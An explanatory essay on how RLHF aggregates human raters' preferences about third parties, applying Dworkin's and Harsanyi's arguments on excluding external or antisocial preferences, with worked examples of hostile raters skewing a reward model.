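# External and antisocial preferences among human raters of AI outputs

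## How people rate AI outputs, and when a rating is about someone else

An external preference is about what other people get or how someone treats them, while a personal preference is about what one gets or does oneself. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew this distinction in the 1970s and argued that collective decisions should not count external preferences alongside personal ones. The economist John Harsanyi would have excluded only the sadistic, envious and malicious ones. Both were writing about how a society should add up what its members want. The same problem now arises in AI because developers train AI systems partly on the judgments of people who compare the systems' outputs, and many outputs concern someone other than the rater.

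A rater is a person who compares or scores AI outputs, and whose judgments developers use to train or steer an AI. Some raters are paid contractors, and others are users who press a thumbs-up button. A rater who picks the clearer of two explanations of compound interest is judging something she might want for herself. If the two replies are about her neighbor, her choice also concerns how the AI should treat him, and it may reflect her fondness for him, her dislike of him, or her views about what he deserves. The dataset records which reply she picked but usually not why.

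### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made such ratings important. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to continue text and answer questions in conversation, and then follow four steps.

Raters see a prompt with two or more replies and choose the best one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers ask raters which output best meets a stated criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased, and call the answers "preferences". In many interfaces, raters also indicate how strongly they favor the reply they chose. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, with four degrees of preference for each reply and no option for a tie.

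Developers then pool the comparisons from all raters into one dataset. Information about the strength of preferences tends to be lost at this stage. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's researchers collected eight degrees of preference but trained on a binary signal of which reply won. Some variants of the method keep a margin for strength. Pooling is a form of aggregation because it combines many raters' judgments into one result, even if nobody thought of it as choosing a voting rule. RLHF assumes that a single true standard of quality lies behind everyone's answers and that departures from it are noise. Conitzer and colleagues argue that this assumption makes the aggregation opaque or flawed when raters really want different things.

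The third step is to fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the ratings to predict how highly people would rate an output. It gives every reply a number, r. The usual assumption links the numbers to the choices as follows:

P(a rater picks B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

A rater is equally likely to pick either output if the scores are equal, and more likely to pick B if B's score is higher. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss the general form of this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, which holds that people mostly choose what they consider better, with random error. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

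Last, developers use the reward model to train the AI. The AI writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because the scores only approximate what people want, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the AI directly on the same comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization.

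Raters therefore have real influence over how an AI behaves, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) states in strong terms. That influence extends to the AI's replies to people the raters will never meet.

### How much human ratings still matter in late 2026

Developers now use other signals alongside human comparisons. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check. For many other tasks, they can ask another AI to judge the answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles (the constitution), and instead of a human rater, a language model picks whichever of two replies better fits a principle. Developers also have AI graders apply rubrics, which are checklists for a particular prompt.

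AI feedback is attractive mainly because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. He reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. People outside the companies don't know what proportions of human and AI feedback went into the newest models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and not very open about how they do it.

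Developers' own documents only partly describe how they use human ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that post-training (everything after the initial training on text) is aimed at the values in the company's constitution, and that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and says that training may draw on chats in which a user pressed a feedback button. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says that the post-training of that somewhat older model included human-preference data.

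It is less clear whether OpenAI used preference ratings to train GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) emphasizes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, which helps it follow OpenAI's written guidelines and policies. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions with OpenAI's products, data created by vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from earlier GPT models. It doesn't mention preference ratings, but these categories are broad enough to include them.

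At least some leading models are still trained partly on human ratings, in an unknown proportion. Switching to written principles would not remove the problem of external preferences, because somebody has to write the principles and, as Conitzer and colleagues note, somebody has to decide who gets a say in them. Using AI judges would not remove it either. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. If that is right, an AI judge biased against some group would apply that bias far more consistently than a crowd of people would.

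### Personal, benevolent, moral and hostile preferences

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write to a tenant who is two months behind on rent. Raters choose between a mild letter that offers a payment plan and one that demands the full sum within a week and calls the tenant a freeloader.

One rater manages apartments herself and picks the mild letter because it is short and she could reuse it at work. Her preference is personal, since it concerns what she would get from the assistant. Another rater picks the mild letter because he hopes the tenant can stay in his home. His preference is benevolent, meaning an external preference that another person fare better.

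A third rater picks the harsh letter because she thinks people ought to pay what they owe and leniency would be unfair to the tenants who paid on time. Her preference is moral because she wants the landlord to treat the tenant as she believes is right, whether or not that is good for the tenant. She might well have removed the word "freeloader", but she can only choose between two finished letters. A fourth rater picks the harsh letter because he despises people who fall behind and likes the idea of this tenant being humiliated. His is a hostile, or antisocial, preference, which is an external preference that another person fare worse, held for its own sake, as in sadism, malice, envy or resentment.

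These last two raters produce the same entry in the dataset. Another rater could produce it without wishing anything on the tenant, if the instructions asked which letter would be more *effective* and she judged that threats work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating judgments like hers, made under one particular norm, as what the rater prefers all things considered. They also list antisocial preferences as a known difficulty for any approach that aligns AI with what people prefer.

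The line between moral and hostile preferences is sometimes unclear, most obviously in the case of punishment. Someone who believes that a cruel man deserves to suffer wants him to fare worse for its own sake. Whether that preference counts as moral or hostile depends on how much weight one gives to the belief that he deserves it, and on whether that belief is the person's actual motive, which people do not always report accurately.

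### Hostility is not the same as self-interest

A preference can be very bad for someone else without being hostile. Suppose a rater who is next on the waiting list for the tenant's apartment also picks the harsh letter, because he hopes the tenant will leave. He would be delighted if the tenant left for a nicer place, whereas the rater who wanted to see the tenant humiliated would be disappointed. The test is whether the rater would be fully satisfied if he got his own gain without the other person's loss. The man on the waiting list would be, so his preference is personal, however selfish.

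The test can also identify a hostile rater, who would choose the harsh letter even if he had no apartment to gain, and might give up something of his own to see the tenant receive the letter.

A sadist's preference is about someone else even though he gets pleasure from it, because he enjoys the harm itself. Nobody could give him that pleasure without harming someone, except by deceiving him. Envy is similar. An envious person may say he only wants to be equal, but he would welcome the other person's loss even if he gained nothing from it.

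The distinction between selfish and hostile preferences matters because self-interested preferences that harm others are common. Two applicants for one job each want an outcome that is bad for the other. A rule that excluded every preference whose satisfaction hurts somebody would exclude most ordinary competition and a large share of personal preferences. But the tenant may reasonably not care about the distinction, because he gets the same letter whether the rater who chose it was selfish or hostile.

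### Most people affected are not raters

The landlord is the user, and the tenant is a person affected, meaning anyone an output is about or affects, whether or not they are also the user or a rater. The raters who shaped how the assistant behaves are probably strangers to both men, and the tenant may never learn that an AI wrote the letter.

For Conitzer and colleagues, developers would ideally take into account the preferences of everyone an AI system affects. Developers usually cannot ask everyone, so they must pick a smaller group to stand in for the rest. Small children and animals may need someone else to represent them in any case.

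A well-drawn sample of raters can include the right share of tenants, for example, but it will almost never include the particular person an output is about. Other tenants in the sample might object to the harsh letter partly because they could get one like it some day. The ratings would still leave out the stake of the tenant who receives it, which is probably the largest of anyone's.

### Ten raters and a reply about W

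For example, a user asks an assistant about a woman, W. Reply A is respectful toward her and reply B is demeaning, but they contain the same information and differ only in how they treat her. Ten raters compare the replies, one of whom happens to be W.

| Raters | Preferred reply | Strength per person | Head count | Summed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hostile raters | B | 1 | 5 for B | 5 for B |
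| Three well-wishers | A | 1 | 3 for A | 3 for A |
| W | A | 4 | 1 for A | 4 for A |
| One indifferent rater | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins 5 to 4 by head count, but A wins 7 to 5 when strengths of preference are added up, because W gains 4 units from A while the eight others with a preference gain only 1 unit each from their preferred output. On the eight-point scale described earlier, W would mark the strongest preference for A, and the other eight would mark the weakest preference for their side. Adding up the strengths assumes that a unit means the same for each person, which is contested in economics and philosophy but taken as given here.

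Standard RLHF counts how many raters prefer each reply and ignores how strongly they prefer it. If developers leave out the indifferent rater, five of the nine remaining comparisons favor B, and the reward model fits them best when B scores higher than A by ln(5/4), or about 0.22. The final step of training can magnify this small gap. Suppose the AI was equally likely to give either reply at the start, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of B against A are then (5/4)^10, or roughly 9 to 1, so the assistant demeans W about 90 percent of the time.

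If developers instead weighted each comparison by its strength, A would lead by ln(7/5), and the same calculation would have the assistant give the respectful reply about 97 percent of the time. (Real reward models learn from huge numbers of different prompts, so no single comparison has this much control.)

It is more realistic to assume that W is not in the pool. The five hostile raters then outnumber the three well-wishers, and since all eight care equally, B wins 5 to 3 by both head count and summed strength. Weighting by strength no longer helps W. With the same penalty as before, the assistant gives the demeaning reply more than 99 percent of the time.

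## The view that all preferences about other people should be left out

Dworkin aimed his argument at utilitarianism, the theory that a public decision is right if it satisfies people's preferences overall better than any alternative would. He doubted that any familiar form of utilitarianism was the best theory available, but he thought a loose version of it guided much of the politics of Western democracies. He asked what that version needs in order to keep its main attraction, which is that it treats people as equals. A utilitarian weighs everyone's preferences by strength alone. Dworkin claimed that this method stops treating people as equals once it includes preferences about what other people should get.

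Ronald Dworkin made this argument in a 1976 essay for *The New York Review of Books* about Marco DeFunis, a white applicant whom the University of Washington's law school had rejected while admitting minority applicants with lower scores. He developed it in two chapters of *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), "Reverse Discrimination" and "What Rights Do We Have?" He revised it in "Is There a Right to Pornography?" (1981), later reprinted as "Do We Have a Right to Pornography?"

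### Scarce medicine and a swimming pool

In the first of two cases from *Taking Rights Seriously*, a community has too little of some medicine. Many of its citizens are healthy racists with no stake in who gets the medicine, but they would rather it go to a white patient than to a black patient who needs it more. If officials add the racists' preferences to those of the patients, the white patient may get it. Dworkin calls this self-defeating, because the medicine no longer goes where it does the most for people's own lives. It is also unequal, because the more strongly other people believe the black patient is less worthy of concern, the worse his chances are.

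In the second case, which involves no hatred, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater. Some residents who never swim favor the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin says that including these residents is a form of double counting, since each swimmer benefits from his own preference and again from the preference of a neighbor who enjoys his success. Suppose 40 residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 do neither but side with the swimmers. The pool wins 55 to 45 if all preferences count, but the theater wins 45 to 40 if only personal ones do.

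Some preferences look personal but depend on external ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart goes through Dworkin's examples in his critical essay *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992). A white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black applicants so that his own chances improve has a personal preference, which Dworkin would count however ugly its effects. A white student who wants white classmates because he is prejudiced against black people also wants something for himself, a certain kind of company. But he wouldn't want it without the prejudice, so Dworkin treats the preference as external and would leave it out.

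### How much weight each person gets

A short formula makes the charge of double counting exact. Let w_i stand for how well an outcome satisfies person i's personal preferences. Let c_ij stand for how much i cares about person j, with positive numbers for goodwill, negative numbers for ill will and zero for indifference. Person i's total utility is then

u_i = w_i + Σ c_ij · w_j  (summing over every other person j)

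Adding up everyone's utility and collecting the terms that contain w_j gives person j a total weight of

1 + Σ c_ij  (summing over every other person i)

In j's weight, the 1 is her own stake and the rest is how other people feel about her. In the medicine case, suppose the black patient would gain 8 units from the drug and the white patient 5. Ten racist citizens each have c = −0.05 toward the black patient and +0.05 toward the white patient. The patients' weights are then 0.5 and 1.5, so the black patient's gain counts as 4 and the white patient's as 7.5.

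In the ten-rater example, W has 4 units at stake and everyone else with a preference has 1, so c is −0.25 for each of the five hostile raters and +0.25 for each of the three well-wishers. W's weight is 1 − 1.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. The respectful reply still wins by 2 units, the same margin as when strengths were added up (7 to 5). But only 2 of W's 4 units count, because the other raters on balance dislike her. Leaving out all external preferences sets every c to zero and restores her weight to 1.

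The formula covers people who care how well or badly others fare, but not someone who wants the theater closed, regardless of anyone's welfare, because he thinks plays are immoral. Moral preferences like this would need their own term, which Dworkin would also delete.

### From double counting to contradiction

By 1981 Dworkin no longer insisted on the phrase "double counting". He said he had meant it as a summary of his argument, which he restated with two new examples.

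One is about Sarah, who lives under a constitution that counts everyone's preferences equally. If the constitution declared that Sarah's preferences count twice, nobody would call it egalitarian. Now suppose it says nothing of the kind, but a surprising number of people love Sarah and strongly prefer that her preferences count twice. If officials count this preference along with all the others, Sarah ends up with much more than she otherwise would, and the equal constitution works like the unequal one. (Fifty admirers who each care about Sarah one-fiftieth as much as about themselves are enough to give her a weight of 2.)

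A utilitarian can answer that he is only recording the fact that the admirers will be disappointed if Sarah gets no special treatment, not endorsing their opinion. The other example, a Nazi, is meant to show why this answer fails. The Nazi prefers that Aryans get more of what they want and Jews less, because of who they are. Utilitarianism rests on the claim that nobody is more entitled than anyone else to have his preferences satisfied. If that claim is true, the Nazi's theory of justice is false and officials have a duty to oppose it. They cannot also have a duty to work toward what he wants as diligently as they would for someone who likes poetry, or push-pin, a children's game. Unlike a taste for poetry or push-pin, the Nazi's preference conflicts with utilitarianism because it is a rival theory about who should get what.

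Dworkin saw one way for a utilitarian to count the Nazi's political theory and his own equally without contradiction. The utilitarian could retreat to the position that adding up preferences is only a method for choosing among political theories, including these two. Dworkin set this option aside because the utilitarianism he was discussing is meant to be a complete theory of justice. An AI developer might find the option more tempting, and say that it has a procedure for settling how a model behaves but no view about what anyone is owed. But the developer would then have no principled complaint if the procedure produced a model that demeans W.

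The Nazi's preference contradicts utilitarianism much more clearly than the preferences of Sarah's admirers do. Dworkin says that preferences based on affection also conflict with utilitarianism, even when no theory lies behind them. But a mother can hope her son gets a job without thinking he is entitled to more than the other applicants. Counting her preference could distort the total, but the preference doesn't contradict the principle of counting everyone equally.

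### Why Dworkin proposed rights instead of a filter

Dworkin thought that nobody could remove external preferences before counting, though that is the obvious remedy if they cause the problem. Hart quotes him as calling a utilitarianism that really excludes them a "practical impossibility", because personal and external preferences are mixed together in the same votes.

In a 1981 essay, Dworkin argues that better information would not solve this. He was responding to a British government committee on obscenity, which wanted to let adults use most pornography in private but restrict its public display. People object to explicit posters in the street for different reasons. One person finds them ugly there, as he might dislike neon lights in a pretty village. Another worries about the attitudes to sex that her children will pick up. A third resents being reminded of what his neighbors are getting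 away with. Many people have several of these reasons at once, and Dworkin thinks our ordinary vocabulary for motives is too coarse to separate the part that depends on moral condemnation from the rest. The same difficulty arises with ratings of AI outputs.

Dworkin therefore proposed rights that act as trumps, meaning that someone who has a right can insist on it even if the community as a whole would be better off overriding it. A society identifies the decisions that external preferences are likely to tip and forbids those decisions in advance, instead of inspecting each preference. Under his right of political independence, nobody may lose goods or opportunities because others think he should have less on account of who he is, or because they care less about him than about other people. This protects Jews from the preferences of Nazis, and everyone who isn't Sarah from the preferences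 of her admirers. A parallel right of moral independence protects people whose way of life others consider degrading.

Rights also let Dworkin avoid having to either count or ignore every objection with mixed motives. Ignoring every objection to the posters that might contain some moralism would be unfair to people with a real stake in their own surroundings and their children's upbringing, but counting them all would allow contempt to determine the policy. He would allow a restriction that rests on mixed motives as long as it does no serious damage to the people it restricts, even by their own judgment. A city could ban indecent advertisements and confine the shops to certain districts, but it couldn't stop people from reading what they like at home. The equivalent for an AI system would be a limit on its outputs that holds regardless of what raters prefer.

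### Does ignoring a neighbor's goodwill treat him as an equal?

Hart denied that the pool case involves double counting. The swimmer and the neighbor each have one preference, and each preference counts once. Real double counting would be like giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. If officials ignored the neighbor because he was disinterested, they would be undercounting him, which is presumably just as bad.

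The formula shows that Hart is counting the people who hold preferences, each of whom enters the sum only once, while Dworkin is counting the people the preferences are about. In the example with 40 swimmers and 15 sympathetic neighbors, each swimmer's stake gets a weight of 55/40, or 1.375, while a theatergoer's gets 1. Both descriptions are accurate. The remaining dispute is whether equality requires equal weight for everyone's opinions or for everyone's life.

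Dworkin replied that Hart would have a point if the neighbor were casting a vote. Someone who uses his only vote to support Sarah's success has no other, and if officials discard it, he can complain that they have cheated him of his share of power. But preferences in a utilitarian sum don't get used up. If the neighbor wants a library, that wish counts in full whether or not he also has a wish about swimmers, so leaving out the wish about swimmers doesn't reduce his influence over what he gets for himself. Dworkin's concession about votes matters for ratings, because a rater who picks one of two replies out of goodwill toward W gets no second choice in which to record what she would like for herself.

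Hart also argues that the complaint about double counting doesn't apply to hostile preferences. When some people want to deny others a liberty, they aren't adding support to anyone else's personal preference. If the objection is that such preferences express contempt, it concerns their content, not the fact that they are external. He also doubts that losing to a hostile majority means being treated as inferior. Their defeat may mean only that the losers are too few and should persuade more people. Campaigners for the reform of England's laws against homosexuality lost several times before they succeeded.

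According to Dworkin, this gets cause and effect backwards. His complaint is that the minority loses because other people already despise how it lives, not that the vote causes the contempt. If there were good evidence that some sexual practice led to violent crime, which Dworkin thought incredible in the case of homosexuality, a ban on those grounds would carry the regretful message Hart describes, that not everyone's interests can be protected at once. But if the ban succeeds only when officials count the majority's disgust, the message is that some people must do without because others find them disgusting.

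That is a good answer in the hostile cases. W has a real grievance if an assistant demeans her because five raters dislike her, even if the count was fair. The answer is much weaker in the swimming pool case. A theatergoer there loses because fifteen neighbors admire athletes, not because anyone despises him. He may feel that the decision was none of their business, but it is hard to see an insult in it. Hart's remark about content explains the difference between these cases more simply than Dworkin's distinction does.

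### Preferences that are fair but still leave someone exposed

Even a perfect filter for external preferences can leave people unprotected. Hart notes that a majority may want to silence a speaker because it fears for its own prosperity or security, and those are personal preferences. Giving everyone a weight of 1 doesn't prevent a majority from outnumbering a minority. For instance, if an assistant's raters included many landlords and few tenants, the landlords might favor threatening letters simply because they want their rent. Hart concludes that some liberties are too valuable to depend on how many people favor them, and that anyone defending those liberties has to explain why they are valuable.

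Hart also argued that if rights exist only to stop prejudice from deciding the outcome when preferences are counted, people in a society that loses its prejudices also lose their rights. On the same view, people have no rights against a tyrant who ignores the general welfare, because he counts no preferences that prejudice could distort. Hart thought it "fantastic" to say that people who may not worship or love as they choose should complain chiefly of inequality. By that reasoning, a tyrant could remove the wrong by forbidding everyone all religion and all sex.

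Dworkin accepted much of this but denied that it damaged his argument. He was asking which rights a person must accept if she already accepts utilitarianism, and he did not think that any combination of utilitarianism and rights would turn out to be the best theory. He thought rights matter when a decision that injures some people seems to make the community better off, so the concept isn't needed to condemn Nero. On liberty, he asked how someone who thinks an unrestricted count of preferences treats a sexual minority as equals can object that they have lost their liberty when the count goes against them. That person presumably accepts that such counts justify many other restrictions.

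The argument leaves open what sort of right it produces. A right that merely corrects for preferences that should never have been counted doesn't override the general welfare, correctly measured, and looks more like a correction to the measurement. In a 1978 article, Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, questioned how Dworkin's rights relate to welfare. Dworkin's later essay describes rights as trumps over the unrestricted version of utilitarianism, which counts every preference and is roughly the version he thought people used in practice. On this reading, a right can override the count officials actually make and, in doing so, correct it to the one they should have made.

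### Kindness, charity and a sense of justice

The most common worry about the view is that it discards people's better preferences along with their worse ones. Winger, a New York lawyer, raised this worry in a letter responding to the DeFunis essay, arguing that any case for a welfare program or for charity has to depend on external preferences. Hart gave the example of Parliament legalizing private sex between men in England in 1967. He thought the disinterested wishes of liberal heterosexuals may well have been decisive, and asked who could say that counting those wishes had denied anybody equal treatment.

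Dworkin did not object to what those liberals did. He thought citizens should campaign and vote for what they believe is just, and he agreed that a democracy has to be able to vote for welfare programs, foreign aid and conservation for later generations. He objected to treating the popularity of a belief about justice as part of the proof that it is correct. The liberals of the 1960s told their fellow citizens that the old law was unjust, without citing the number of liberals who disliked it as a reason. The case for reform would have been just as strong with hardly any heterosexual support, although the reform would not then have happened.

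This reply allows benevolent voting, but only by distinguishing voting on a decision from calculating which decision would be just, using people's preferences as data. People may vote from any motive, including concern for strangers. Preferences about other people are excluded only from the calculation.

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, noted in the *Duke Law Journal* (1983) that Dworkin's scheme would not let people form their political preferences on utilitarian grounds. This is a strange result for a purified form of utilitarianism. If a citizen favors whatever policy would satisfy the most preferences overall, her preference depends on everyone else's, which makes it external. The scheme would exclude her preference but count that of a neighbor who cares only about his property taxes.

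In the formula, Ely's citizen has c = 1 toward every other person. She adds the same amount to everyone else's weight, so she neither favors Sarah nor harms W. Dworkin's worry about equality is about uneven concern, and hers is even, so it gives no reason to exclude her preferences about others. Dworkin could say that excluding them does no harm either, because if everyone's personal preferences are already in the sum, a person who wants to satisfy them all has nothing to add. But this holds only if the sum includes everyone the decision affects.

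### What happens when the person affected is not a rater

The people in Dworkin's cases all belong to the community whose preferences officials are weighing. The patients, the swimmers and Sarah each have a personal preference that counts, and the filter prevents other people's preferences about them from adding to its weight or reducing it. The person an output is about is seldom one of the raters, so the table shows W's weight both with and without her in the pool.

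| | All preferences count | Only personal preferences count |
|---|---|---|
| W is a rater | 0.5 | 1 |
| W is not a rater | −0.5 | 0 |

If W is absent and every preference counts, her weight is negative, which means that an output scores higher the worse it is for her. The filter prevents that, but it raises her weight only to zero, because it removes the preferences of the three well-wishers along with those of the five hostile raters, and the last rater was indifferent. Dworkin wanted each person to count for one, but W, who has the most at stake, counts for nothing here. With no votes left, the reward model learns nothing from this comparison about how an assistant should speak of W, so the assistant relies on whatever it learned from its original training text or from other comparisons.

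Ratings about harm to third parties mostly express preferences about other people. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find out where his former girlfriend has moved, and a hundred raters compare a refusal with a helpful answer. Three have been stalked and want assistants to refuse such requests, partly for their own protection. Two would like such help themselves one day. The other 95 have no personal stake but prefer the refusal, because they are concerned for the woman or think helping would be wrong. A filter on external preferences discards those 95 ratings. The refusal still wins, 3 to 2, but it would have lost if two of the three had been absent. The filter would also discard ratings of this kind on replies that defame someone, publish a private address or insult a group to which no rater belongs.

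The view also has an advantage to weigh against this loss, even when no rater is hostile. Raters who adore a famous singer might prefer an assistant that plays down her tax fraud, but not mind if it describes an unknown accountant's in full. None of them wishes the accountant ill, but he is treated worse than the singer because fewer people care about him, as in Sarah's case. Dworkin's view identifies this as unfair, and a rule aimed only at malice would miss it.

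Taken literally, the filter would remove far more than ratings about third parties. A contractor may pick the clearer of two answers to a stranger's question about compound interest without having any use for either, and her preference is then about what the stranger gets. If developers applied Dworkin's distinction strictly, they would keep mainly the ratings that users give to their own conversations. Those users can say whether a letter suits them, but they are poorly placed to speak for its recipient.

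It seems sensible to treat the contractor's rating as her estimate of what the user would want rather than as her own preference, in which case it can still be counted. But then a rater who picks the respectful reply may also be estimating what W would want, and Dworkin's argument gives no reason to discard that estimate.

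## The view that only hostile preferences should be left out

A narrower filter would remove the five hostile ratings of W and keep the three kind ones. The economist John Harsanyi defended a similar rule in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He was a utilitarian, but he left out "all clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

Harsanyi relied on preferences because of a principle he called preference autonomy, that only a person's own wants can ultimately determine what is good or bad for him. To explain why people sometimes want things that are bad for them, he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in behavior and may rest on mistakes or strong emotion. True preferences, which he later called informed preferences, are those a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and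 a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought society should count the true ones. Excluding hostile preferences is a further step, because he allowed that they might well be true preferences.

### Why ill will has no claim on others

Harsanyi bases people's moral duties to one another on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill toward X gives a person a reason to help X get what he wants, but no amount of it can oblige that person to help X hurt Y out of sheer malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, though "not with his whole personality", because the hostile part of him is excluded when defining the common good. The rule therefore excludes only a rater's hostile preferences. If a rater despises W, his preferences about how an assistant should explain compound interest, or how it should treat the rater himself, still count.

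Even if goodwill toward X doesn't oblige anyone to help him hurt Y, it doesn't follow that X's malice should get no weight. Goodwill doesn't oblige anyone to help X take a job from Y either, yet a utilitarian counts X's wish for the job and weighs it against Y's. A utilitarian could weigh malice too, and expect it to be outweighed. The best reply is that a friend of both men can hope X gets the job and still be sorry for Y, but if she shares X's wish to see Y hurt, she no longer feels goodwill toward Y.

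Harsanyi noted that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that others exist and are in torment, and enjoys the thought. He concluded that it is better that this deluded sadist be pleased than sad. In Smart's view, sadism is bad because of its effects. A utilitarian who follows him counts the sadist's pleasure and trusts that the victim's pain will outweigh it.

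Whether that trust is justified depends on how many raters are on each side and how strong their preferences are. If W had no well-wishers, the five hostile raters would outweigh her by 5 units to 4. Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take for something are good evidence of how much it matters to them, and his example was someone who risks his life to get a university education. By the same measure, a zealot who would risk his life to hurt his enemies has a very strong preference. Smart's approach is therefore least reliable when hatred is widespread or intense, which is when W most needs protection.

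Harsanyi knew that his list of four vices was not a definition. He mentioned Leonard Nelson, a German philosopher who thought people had to respect only one another's legitimate interests, but complained that Nelson gave no clear formal criterion of legitimacy. Harsanyi wrote that a satisfactory theory of legitimacy would be a major step forward, but he left it for another occasion.

### What the filter does for W

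With the hostile ratings gone, the respectful reply wins 4 to 0, or 3 to 0 if W is not a rater. No remaining comparison favors the demeaning reply, so the reward model predicts the choices better the further it scores the respectful reply above the demeaning one, with no finite gap that fits best. In practice developers limit how far training can push the gap, but the assistant would still almost never demean W. If W is not a rater, the filter would need to catch only three of the five hostile raters to turn the respectful reply's 5 to 3 defeat into a 3 to 2 win.

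The rule sets every negative c in the weight formula to zero and keeps the positive ones. Nobody in the pool can then have a weight below 1, but people with well-wishers have a weight above 1.

| Which preferences count | W's weight if she is a rater | W's weight if she is not |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only personal ones | 1 | 0 |
| All except hostile ones | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The rule still lets popular people like Sarah count for more. Suppose a user asks whether W or her colleague V was to blame for a failed project, and a reply that blames V would benefit W by 4 units and harm V by 6. If both women are raters and only W has friends in the pool, those friends' preferences raise the total for blaming V to 7, so that reply wins even though it does more harm than good to the two women. If neither woman is a rater, V's weight is zero, and a reply that benefits W slightly wins however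 much it harms V.

The filter also misses harm that annotators fail to notice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the case of annotators who are mostly insensitive to some form of discrimination. These annotators might prefer a discriminatory reply because it is shorter or friendlier, and the filter would keep all their ratings.

### A later and wider exclusion

Harsanyi returned to the subject in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). By 1995 he wanted to exclude all external preferences, even altruistic ones, according to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). Ng's report is second-hand, but he thanks Harsanyi for comments on the paper, so a gross misreading is unlikely. If Ng is right, the best-known defender of excluding only hostile preferences came to hold a view close to Dworkin's.

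Ng presumes that Harsanyi's reason was double counting, and he illustrates the problem with two people. The first cares only about his own welfare. The second also cares about the first person's welfare, half as much as her own. Outcome x gives them welfare of 2 and 7, while outcome y gives them 6 and 2. Total welfare is higher in x, by 9 to 8. If society adds up utilities instead, which include the second person's concern for the first, the total is higher in y, by 11 to 10. Her concern for him then leaves her with welfare of 2 instead of 7, even though she prefers x, which gives her a utility of 8 against 5 in y.

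Ng would count a mother's suffering over the loss of her child like anyone else's suffering. He would leave out only what he calls pure concern for others, which affects what a person would choose without affecting how she feels. To show that pure concern exists, he imagines a devil who offers someone a choice between two buttons. The first gives her enormous happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives her very slightly less happiness and gives everyone else a pleasant life. She will remember nothing afterward, so guilt can't reduce her happiness, but Ng still expects most people to press the second button.

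Ng's distinction has an awkward consequence: a sadist's actual enjoyment would seem to count, because it is a feeling too. This hardly matters for ratings, because the five hostile raters will probably never learn what the assistant tells a stranger about W next year. They will then get no enjoyment from it, so on Ng's account their malice should have no weight.

The pure concern of the three well-wishers should also get no weight, but only if the welfare of the person they care about already counts in full. Ng states this condition, and ratings often fail to meet it. The two-person example does meet it. But if W is not a rater, her own stake counts for nothing. Her well-wishers then raise her weight from 0 to 0.75, which is less than the 1 she would have as a rater, so she is not counted twice. The narrow rule of 1977 is therefore better than the wider rule for a pool of strangers who judge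 replies about absent people, although the wider rule is fairer in a community where everyone affected takes part.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point using an earlier theorem of Harsanyi's. Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions of rationality, what is best for society must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. They argue that this theorem fits most naturally with preferences about one's own welfare, and that the preferences developers elicit from raters may be quite different.

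### Negative altruism, envy and pride

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied Harsanyi's exclusion to AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wants machines to start out uncertain about what people prefer and to learn it from their behavior. In his model, which works like the weight formula, Alice and Bob each have a caring factor toward the other, and a robot tries to maximize the sum of their utilities. If Alice's caring factor is negative, she has hostile preferences, which Russell calls negative altruism. He thinks designers could reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" and ignore such preferences.

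Russell quotes Harsanyi's sentence about helping X hurt Y, but ends the quotation before the words about sadism, ill will and malice. Without those words, the sentence would rule out any duty to help someone hurt a third person, even in self-defense. Harsanyi claimed only that nobody has a duty to help someone hurt another person for the sake of hurting them.

Suppose Bob's caring factor toward Alice is 0.5 and hers toward him is −0.5. If Robbie adds up their utilities, Alice's well-being has a weight of 1.5 and Bob's has a weight of 0.5. Setting Alice's negative factor to zero raises Bob's weight to 1, but Alice's stays at 1.5 because Bob cares about her. Russell accepts that a kind person may end up with less than a selfish one, and says that Bob would be at peace with this, like a parent with a newborn daughter. That comparison fits less well when Alice is an adult who would enjoy seeing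 Bob suffer.

Sadism and malice are easier to deal with than envy and pride, which Russell thinks are the main sources of negative altruism. He uses "pride" to mean the pleasure of being better off than someone else. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy because his neighbor had lost his wife and all of his children.

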